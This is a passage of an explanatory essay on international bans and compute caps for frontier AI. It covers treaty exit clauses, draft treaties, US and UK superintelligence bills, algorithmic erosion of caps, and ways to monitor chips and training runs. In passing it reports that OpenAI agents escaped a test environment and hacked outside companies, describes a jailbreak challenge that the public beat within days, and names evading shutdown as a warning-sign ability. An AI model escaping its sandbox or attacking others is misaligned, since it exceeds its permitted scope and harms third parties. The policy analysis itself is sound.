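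Aircraft did more to make the treaty obsolete. The treaty capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, which were then experimental, but let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers. By 1941 carrier planes could sink the battleships that had been the negotiators' main concern. A cap on training compute would have a similar weakness if better algorithms produced stronger models from the same number of operations.

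Japan gave notice in December 1934. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one member ended it for all of them two years later.

### How hard should it be to leave?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. A state may leave as the treaty allows, or with the consent of all the other members. If a treaty has no exit clause, its members normally cannot leave unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if those circumstances were an essential basis for its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do under the treaty.

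Most arms treaties have a withdrawal clause, which usually lets a state leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

| Treaty | When a member may leave | Notice | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | After extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | After extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
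| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | After extraordinary events | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | At any time, with reasons | 6 months, longer in war | Five states |
| Paris Agreement | After 3 years | 12 months | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | After 4 years | 12 months | Nobody |

An easy exit makes it safer to join a ban. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 units from a ban but sees a one-in-five chance of a future threat that would make it lose 2 units a month by staying in. If it can leave with six months' notice, its expected loss is 0.2 × 2 × 6 = 2.4, so it joins. If it could not leave during a threat that lasted ten years, its expected loss would be 48, and it would stay out. It would accept any notice period up to 25 months. The other members want the period to be as long as possible because it gives them time to react.

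The table shows no clear link between long notice periods and members staying. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, which is among the easiest to leave, but the treaty has no inspectors, so the Soviet Union could violate it secretly without leaving. Poland and Finland gave six months' notice before leaving the mine ban treaty, which is much better for the other members than a secret violation.

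### Ending an AI ban on purpose

Supporters of a moratorium on AI also need a way to end it once the danger has passed. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looks for one in the Paris Agreement, the Vienna and Montreal ozone treaties, and several weapons treaties: the Biological Weapons Convention, START and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. None sets criteria for ending the treaty as a whole. Some have expiry dates, but these apply whether or not the treaty has achieved its purpose.

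Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to a compute cap and later raise it in steps. He judges possible conditions for raising it by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: the condition should be met only when the risks really are under control, even if companies work hard to satisfy its wording.
2. Sovereignty: members should keep enough freedom that they do not prefer to break the agreement.
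3. Verifiability: everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: governments will trust a method that has worked before.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they also expect large economic gains from AI.

No condition for relaxing the cap does well on all four criteria. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but developers could spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger systems are safe, and somebody who wanted the cap to stay could cause an accident. A joint global AI project would allow more caution, but if the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could block any relaxation by refusing.

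Finke rates only progress in preparedness as highly accurate. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is hard to define. He describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the cap too early.

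Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any government that wants to resume development could block it, a danger that New START also faced. Finke suggests that consent from a chosen subset of members could be enough, which would reduce the problem but leave the others to accept a decision they had opposed.

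### Is four months the right notice period?

Finke would let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is shorter than in roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He is planning for a case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members would then need to be out of the agreement in time to stay ahead, and he chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

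That works only if a member notices the construction at once. A member that gives notice of withdrawal two months after construction begins remains bound until month six, while the outsider's data centre opens in month four. If each training run takes 100 days, the outsider would finish its model after a little over seven months, and the member would finish a larger one after a little over nine. The gap may be tolerable, since the outsider's first model would only match what members could already build under the cap.

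Finke's other figure would allow a longer notice period. The fastest planned construction of a data centre that draws a gigawatt is 12 months, so if the agreement only needed to catch centres of that size, a member that noticed construction after two months could wait ten more. A low cap would require a shorter period. In the earlier example of a large training run, 50,000 chips perform 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a hundred days. Reaching a cap one hundredth as high in the same time would take only 500 chips, which a company might install in an existing building within weeks. Finke accepts that construction could become faster at the smallest scale the agreement restricts. Negotiators would therefore have to set the notice period and the cap together.

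The bigger weakness is that the emergency involves a country outside the treaty. If the United States and China mainly fear each other, the likeliest source of trouble is a member that wants to race. A compute cap alone would not stop that member from building data centres during its notice period, and it could start training the day its withdrawal took effect. The other members would want much more than four months' notice. Negotiators could allow short notice only when an outside country was demonstrably working on frontier AI, though somebody would have to judge the evidence. Finke himself would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

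### Why nobody has left the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has kept all its members. Its exit clause does not explain this, because the Paris Agreement has a very similar clause and the United States has used it twice.

A better explanation is that leaving the ozone treaty stopped being worthwhile. In the earlier example of trade restrictions, a country outside the treaty saved 5 by not replacing its CFCs and lost 0.1 in trade for each member, so leaving 197 other members would cost it 19.7. Once it had converted its factories, it would no longer save the 5. It would regain the right to make gases that few people could legally buy, and a developing country would also lose its money from the Multilateral Fund. Some Chinese foam makers still found CFC-11 profitable in the 2010s, but their government had almost nothing to gain by leaving the treaty for their sake.

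The ozone treaty's flexibility also helped. Industrial countries were supposed to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005. The United States argued that some of its strawberry and tomato growers had no adequate substitute, and the parties let it use more than a third as much that year as it had in 1991. The exemptions shrank as growers found alternatives, although environmental groups had reason to call them a loophole. They also meant that a powerful member never had to choose between its farmers and the treaty.

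A temporary exemption makes sense when the need for the banned product is fading. But Poland's need for mines was growing, because Russia, its most dangerous neighbour, had not joined the ban and was at war in neighbouring Ukraine. The ozone treaty has never been tested in this way, because no country has needed CFCs to defend itself against an invasion.

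## What a ban on frontier AI would forbid

The Montreal Protocol bans a list of chemicals, and a laboratory can test whether a cylinder contains one of them. There is no comparable test for whether an AI model is superintelligent. People who want to restrain AI also disagree about what to restrict. Some want to slow or pause development, while others would cap the training compute of any one model or prohibit superintelligence. Public debate often treats these proposals as one, although a person can favour slowing AI and oppose a ban.

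### Slowing, pausing, prohibiting and capping

Slowing has the most support inside the industry. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for Washington's help.

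The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. They want governments to be able to slow the field later if necessary, but they do not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

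Anthropic's Dario Amodei went a little further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate. None of these proposals specifies what AI companies may never build.

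In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI objects to that omission and argues that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That claim is too strong if researchers could use the extra time to make the technology safe. But he has a point that a slower schedule still leads to superintelligence unless somebody has the power to halt development when the safety work falls behind.

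A pause stops some or all development for a time. The best-known request for one was an open letter in March 2023. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did.

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind that letter, made a different demand in October 2025. Its new statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. A signatory writing in Asia Times called the proposal a global ban rather than a temporary pause. It has no end date, but it is strictly a moratorium because its two conditions could be met.

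ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and let other AI work continue, including defence work. Whether this ban would sacrifice much less than a general pause depends on how early in development governments would have to intervene, since no one knows which training run would produce the first superintelligence.

Governments could handle that uncertainty by capping compute at a level safely below the danger. Most people who propose a cap want it to prevent superintelligence, but it would also stop many models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

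### The British and American bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligent systems and let the government monitor and restrict their "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers could use to make them. It would also require Britain to seek an international ban.

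More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Private members' bills like this one rarely become law without the government's help. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first real debate, for 13 November.

The American bill is broader. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Under the House version, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could not train or modify such models, or release new ones, until a new Department of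 Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, they would need the department's approval.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill's sponsors compare these prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

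Both versions were still in committee in early November. The Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, and one sponsor, Yassamin Ansari, asked her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

### The most detailed draft treaty

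Neither bill could stop a company in another country, so both direct their governments to pursue international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher and three colleagues in November 2025, sets out what such an agreement might contain. Members would mainly promise not to develop superintelligence or allow activities that "materially advance" towards it.

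Any country could join, but the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that administers the rules. Scher's group thinks the agreement needs both countries. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only those two countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

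The limits on training depend on the size of the run. Scher's group calculated how long 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take to reach the main limits. The time for 10<sup>23</sup> operations follows from the same assumptions.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Inspectors must approve | A week to two years |
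| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10<sup>23</sup> | Banned | More than 73 days |

On the same assumptions, a data centre with 50,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than six hours. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were already above that limit. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 3, which xAI released that February, took several hundred times as much compute as the limit would allow.

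Developers of medium-sized models would have to hand over their code, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training run in writing. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a model with 10<sup>23</sup> operations would therefore need permission from two foreign governments. Developers could use only methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method might be evidence of forbidden research.

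Under the chip rules, any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. A single rack of Nvidia's newer servers exceeds that limit. Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above it. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision, but members would not sell them to countries outside the agreement. Access to chips would give countries a reason to join, much as access to the CFC trade did for the ozone treaty.

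Finally, the draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training over many sites, the design of faster AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. The chip provision could still affect products unrelated to AI, because some of the same factory processes make chips for smartphones.

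Scher's group acknowledges that a ban would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets and give governments powers they could abuse. They think letting a handful of company executives control a superintelligence would be a greater threat to liberty. That comparison is convincing only if superintelligence is fairly likely without a ban. Someone who expects AI to progress slowly would be accepting the surveillance to prevent a distant danger.

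### The draft's precedents and rivals

Almost every article in the draft comes with a precedent from an older treaty. For example, the naval powers listed their battleships and scrapped dozens of them in the 1920s, and in 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The draft cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for a ban in advance, but that protocol allows manufacture, which would be far too permissive for superintelligence.

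Scher's group says that precedents show only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Even adoption can be slow. The United States and the Soviet Union did not bring their 1974 limit on nuclear tests into force until 1990, after long disputes over how to verify it.

Taiwan's nuclear inspections may be the most useful precedent. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher's group proposes something similar for AI.

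Earlier proposals would allow more. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global compute cap. That year Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis also proposed letting a single international laboratory develop advanced AI while its member states stopped everyone else from doing so. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, later suggested in *Keep the Future Human* a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a thousand times higher than Scher's. He would also limit the speed at which any model runs to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the full capacity of 100,000 H100s.

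Aguirre's proposal would limit running models, which would restrain a model that became dangerous through heavy use. Scher's draft has no such limit, but it adds a ban on research and is meant to prevent anyone from training such a model.

### Superintelligence is not a molecule

CFC-11 has one carbon atom, three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom. A chemist in any country can identify it without knowing what its owner plans to do with it. Superintelligence is defined by what it can do, and the drafts differ on how much it must be able to do.

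The bill from Sanders and Casar would cover AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A summary of the bill quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* has a much wider definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court would also have to decide whether human performance means that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field.

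The British bill instead covers AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to displace, circumvent or subvert human authorities. This definition avoids comparing machines with people, but it might also cover a specialised hacking system that can only disable a government's networks.

Scher's group defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The only conclusive test of that ability would come too late, so their draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only that the training run was too large, whatever the developer said about its purpose.

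Legislators can also forbid AI with abilities they consider warning signs. The American bill would restrict AI that can evade shutdown commands, conduct unauthorised cyberattacks, help develop biological or chemical weapons, or develop new AI in place of humans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The objection is hard to answer, since Sanders himself cites recent hacking by AI as a reason to act. He could reply that such systems should be illegal until somebody fixes them, and the bill does provide for supervised removal of dangerous abilities, but he could not also claim that the bill bans only hypothetical future AI.

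Another drawback of regulating warning signs is that developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training, when it already exists and someone could steal it. Testers can also miss an ability that users later bring out with better instructions or tools. Scher's group says it would rather limit capabilities than compute, but that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The number of operations used in training is a poor substitute for capability, but it has the advantage that an engineer can estimate it in advance.

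### What a compute cap catches and misses

A cap applies to all large training runs, whatever the model is for. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 may deserve its own rules, but it is not a step towards a machine that outthinks people at everything. Scher's draft would let the technical body exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and other activities it considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. But the cap was supposed to avoid the need to judge what a model will be able to do, and every exemption requires someone to make that judgement.

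Models trained before the ban are a larger gap. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not realistically stop people from using them. The separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models. It would not cover improvements that leave the model's internal numbers unchanged, such as better instructions, more time to work on a problem, or hundreds of copies working together. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a swarm, whose abilities are hard to predict from the number of operations used in training.

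Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's ability for a fraction of what the large one cost to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve several much smaller ones this way. Under a cap, developers could still distill small models from large ones trained before the ban.

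Finally, somebody might invent a kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. Scher's group says its agreement would not be robust to that, which is one reason it wants to restrict research outside today's methods too. But the broader the research ban, the harder it is to distinguish banned research from ordinary computer science.

### How quickly a cap erodes

A tonne of CFC-11 does no more damage because chemists have become better at making it, but a compute cap weakens as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years:

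starting-year equivalent of the cap = cap × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

If the cap is 10<sup>24</sup> and efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the cap after three years would be as capable as one that needed 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the start. If efficiency instead rises tenfold each year, the model would match one that needed 10<sup>27</sup>.

| Yearly gain | What 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is worth after three years | Years until it is worth 10<sup>26</sup> |
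|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4.2 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 2.8 |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.7 |

The threefold figure that Scher's group uses comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. The margin of error runs from five to fourteen months, which corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

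Others think progress has sped up. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. In December 2025 Scher himself published a quick analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 that estimated a yearly gain of between 16-fold and 60-fold, though he warned that it might contain major mistakes. Unlike Ho's estimate, his includes gains from the training that developers do after the initial run. It measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability already reached, and some of them had stronger models to learn from. A cap would stop the supply of new, stronger models, so this rate is probably too high for a world under a ban.

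Other evidence suggests that a cap would erode more slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain that Ho's estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They could attribute less than a 100-fold gain to improvements that help at any scale. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Future improvements of that kind would help much less under a cap, because it would forbid the large runs where they matter most.

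Governments could offset the erosion by lowering the cap. At a threefold gain each year, the cap would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. The draft now allows runs of that smaller size without approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Scher's group concedes that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and doubts that governments could or should monitor them.

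### Would a ban slow the research as well?

Supporters of a ban can reply that these rates describe an industry that is growing very fast. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, many on large numbers of chips, and companies pay for this because better models earn money. A ban would remove much of the compute and most of the profit, even before anyone enforced the restrictions on research. Scher's group estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work.

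Suppose the ban cut algorithmic progress to a fifth of its former speed, so that a decade brought only two years' worth of gains. If efficiency had been tripling each year, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the end of that decade would match a run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the start. Without the slowdown, it would match a run of about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup>. A slowdown of this size would therefore be enough to keep a cap effective for a decade, provided that progress stays steady.

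But progress can come in jumps. Ho's group estimated that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Eight Google researchers published it in 2017 after training models that were tiny by today's standards. A government that restricts access to chips can therefore prevent many experiments and still miss the one that leads to a major advance.

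AI systems may also replace some of the researchers. When Scher's group wrote the draft, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves, so the group focused on restricting training and left most uses of those models unrestricted. By July 2026, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were saying that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to thezvi. If those companies are right, a ban that leaves their best models running would also leave part of the research workforce in place. Scher's group accepts that once such models exist, governments would have to control how people use them as well as what people train.

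Erosion also makes the power to revise the rules unusually important. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States or China could therefore block a tighter cap by withholding approval. The ozone treaty let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, even though those chemicals did not change over time.

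## Whether a ban on frontier AI could be monitored

Scientists found the illegal CFC-11 by sampling the air, but an AI training run leaves no such trace in the air. The critic's second premise is that the other members will not detect a cheat in time. Whether that holds for AI depends on how well they can find and watch the equipment used for training. Nearly every plan for monitoring an AI ban starts with chips.

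### Why monitors would count chips

Chips are easier to monitor than the data and algorithms that progress in AI also depends on. People can copy a file or remember an idea, but a chip can be in only one place, uses electricity whenever it works, and is extremely hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists other bottlenecks in the supply chain besides ASML's machines and TSMC's chip factories. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that frontier AI chips need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count nearly all new frontier chips before they reached customers. A factory for such chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today.

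China is developing its own AI chips, with Huawei in the lead. Production records from Taiwan and South Korea would not cover a chip made entirely in China, so foreign inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories too. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Monitors would have to track new chips, find existing ones, and check that known chips aren't being used to break the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals and found that most of the effort has gone into monitoring known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

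### Registries and production records

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry that records everyone who has held each chip. The registry could reveal that chips are missing, as audits do for nuclear material, but not what the remaining chips compute.

No worldwide registry exists yet, but researchers have made some progress towards one using public information. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

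The owner of a chip may be known even when the building that houses it is not. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only about 15% of the world's chips, though it did not aim to cover small data centres. Governments could locate more by requiring companies to hand over their sales records and declare their sites.

### How big is a forbidden training run?

Whether anyone could spot a violation from outside depends on its size. If each H100 does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculation, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strictest cap anyone has proposed in detail. Each chip, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so all 1,000 would draw 1.4 megawatts. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly the size of xAI's Grok 3, needs 500 times as much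 power to finish in the same time.

| Operations in the run | Who proposes a limit here | To finish in 29 days | To finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Scher's group | 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW | 100 chips, 0.14 MW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Sanders and Casar, Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10,000 chips, 14 MW | 1,000 chips, 1.4 MW |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Nobody | 500,000 chips, 700 MW | 50,000 chips, 70 MW |
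| 10<sup>27</sup> | Aguirre | 1,000,000 chips, 1,400 MW | 100,000 chips, 140 MW |

These figures are rough. Newer chips do more work per watt, and the timings in Scher's draft treaty assume an H100 is about two and a half times as productive, which would cut the 1,000 chips to 400.

### What satellites and electricity meters reveal

The best outward sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and removing that heat usually takes large chillers or cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of large cooling towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

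That clue disappears as the site gets smaller. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested software for finding data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four, all of which drew less than 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find relies on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

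Electricity records can also help identify data centres, which draw nearly constant power, while most offices use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Monitors would need the cooperation of the power company, which a cheating government might control. They would also have many sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Inspectors could visit all the large sites, but the small ones are probably too numerous.

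Today's largest projects are therefore easy to spot. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, xAI is aiming for 1.2 million chips at its Colossus 2 site, which is far too many to hide in an ordinary commercial building. But a run just above a strict cap could take place in one.

This is less damaging to a strict cap than it sounds, because a model trained with slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would probably be far weaker than today's best, and the draft sets its limit low so that small violations are not disastrous. A hidden cluster large enough to use up that margin would be a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government worked hard at concealment, others could not rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a training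 run, and 100,000 could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, more than twice as many as were used to train Grok 3. The critic may therefore be right about a capable state, even for training runs as large as today's frontier runs, if the state can first get that many chips without anyone noticing they are missing.

### Inside a known data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that physical inspection could start at once if governments allowed it, while most other methods needed years of research. Inspectors would count chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. But a data centre with 50,000 H100s could exceed the strict cap in less than a day. Monitoring would have to be continuous, because the twice-yearly visits that failed in Iraq would be useless.

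An inspector can easily confirm that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when no other method gives enough assurance. A total ban is easier to verify than a rule that allows a lot, as with the ban on CFCs. But shutting down the data centres would end the AI services that the draft treaty is meant to preserve, so negotiators who want to keep those services need a way to tell what a working chip is doing.

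One option is to slow the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group could serve customers but not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading anybody's code. This is among the more practical ideas and probably needs only small changes to existing equipment, although new training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

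### Checks built into chips, or attached to them

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification, three of them technical and three dependent on people. They drew partly on interviews with 18 experts and covered only the use of thousands of chips over several months. They conclude that each layer could eventually give useful evidence on its own, but that the technical ones could probably be evaded until engineers solve a long list of problems.

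The first layer is inside the chip. Many AI chips can already block unapproved software at startup or produce a signed statement of which program they are running. With better security, they could also record their work for inspectors to analyse. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also build in a cap on operations, or a licence that the chip needs to keep working, but they concede that such hardware is not ready. It would also not affect the millions of chips already in use unless their owners replaced or modified them.

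Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies had designed. A treaty might require a feature that China has already worried about. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that its H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

Separate devices avoid some of that distrust, because both sides can examine them before installation. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would take measurements such as power use. Another design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitored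 data centres as "not yet finalized".

### Checking the work itself

Monitors could also ask a data centre's operator to prove what its chips have computed. The operator would declare every job and save copies of the model during training. The monitors would then rerun parts of the work that they chose, on a computer both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. This could show that a declared job was genuine, but the monitors would also have to show that the chips had no time left for an undeclared one.

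A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use 14.5 million of them, or 40%, so even a rough account of chip use would expose it. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> would use only 29,000, or 0.08%. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chips' capacity. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at a large plutonium plant, where the measurement error can be larger than the amount of material needed for a bomb.

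No two rival governments have such a trusted computer, and Scher and Thiergart say one would be hard to build. The verifier would need the operator's code and data to repeat the work, so the computer would have to keep both secret from the verifier's government.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

The three layers that depend on people (whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering) are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues note that the first two need no new technology, and intelligence agencies already know how to look for secret weapons projects. A country can also gather intelligence without the other side's permission. But it may be unable to show its evidence to third countries, which have had good reason to doubt intelligence claims since those the United States made about Iraq's weapons.

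The US Securities and Exchange Commission provides a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A bill that has passed the US Senate would offer the same percentages for reporting illegal chip exports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For people in more dangerous countries, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests asylum for the whistleblower's family as well.

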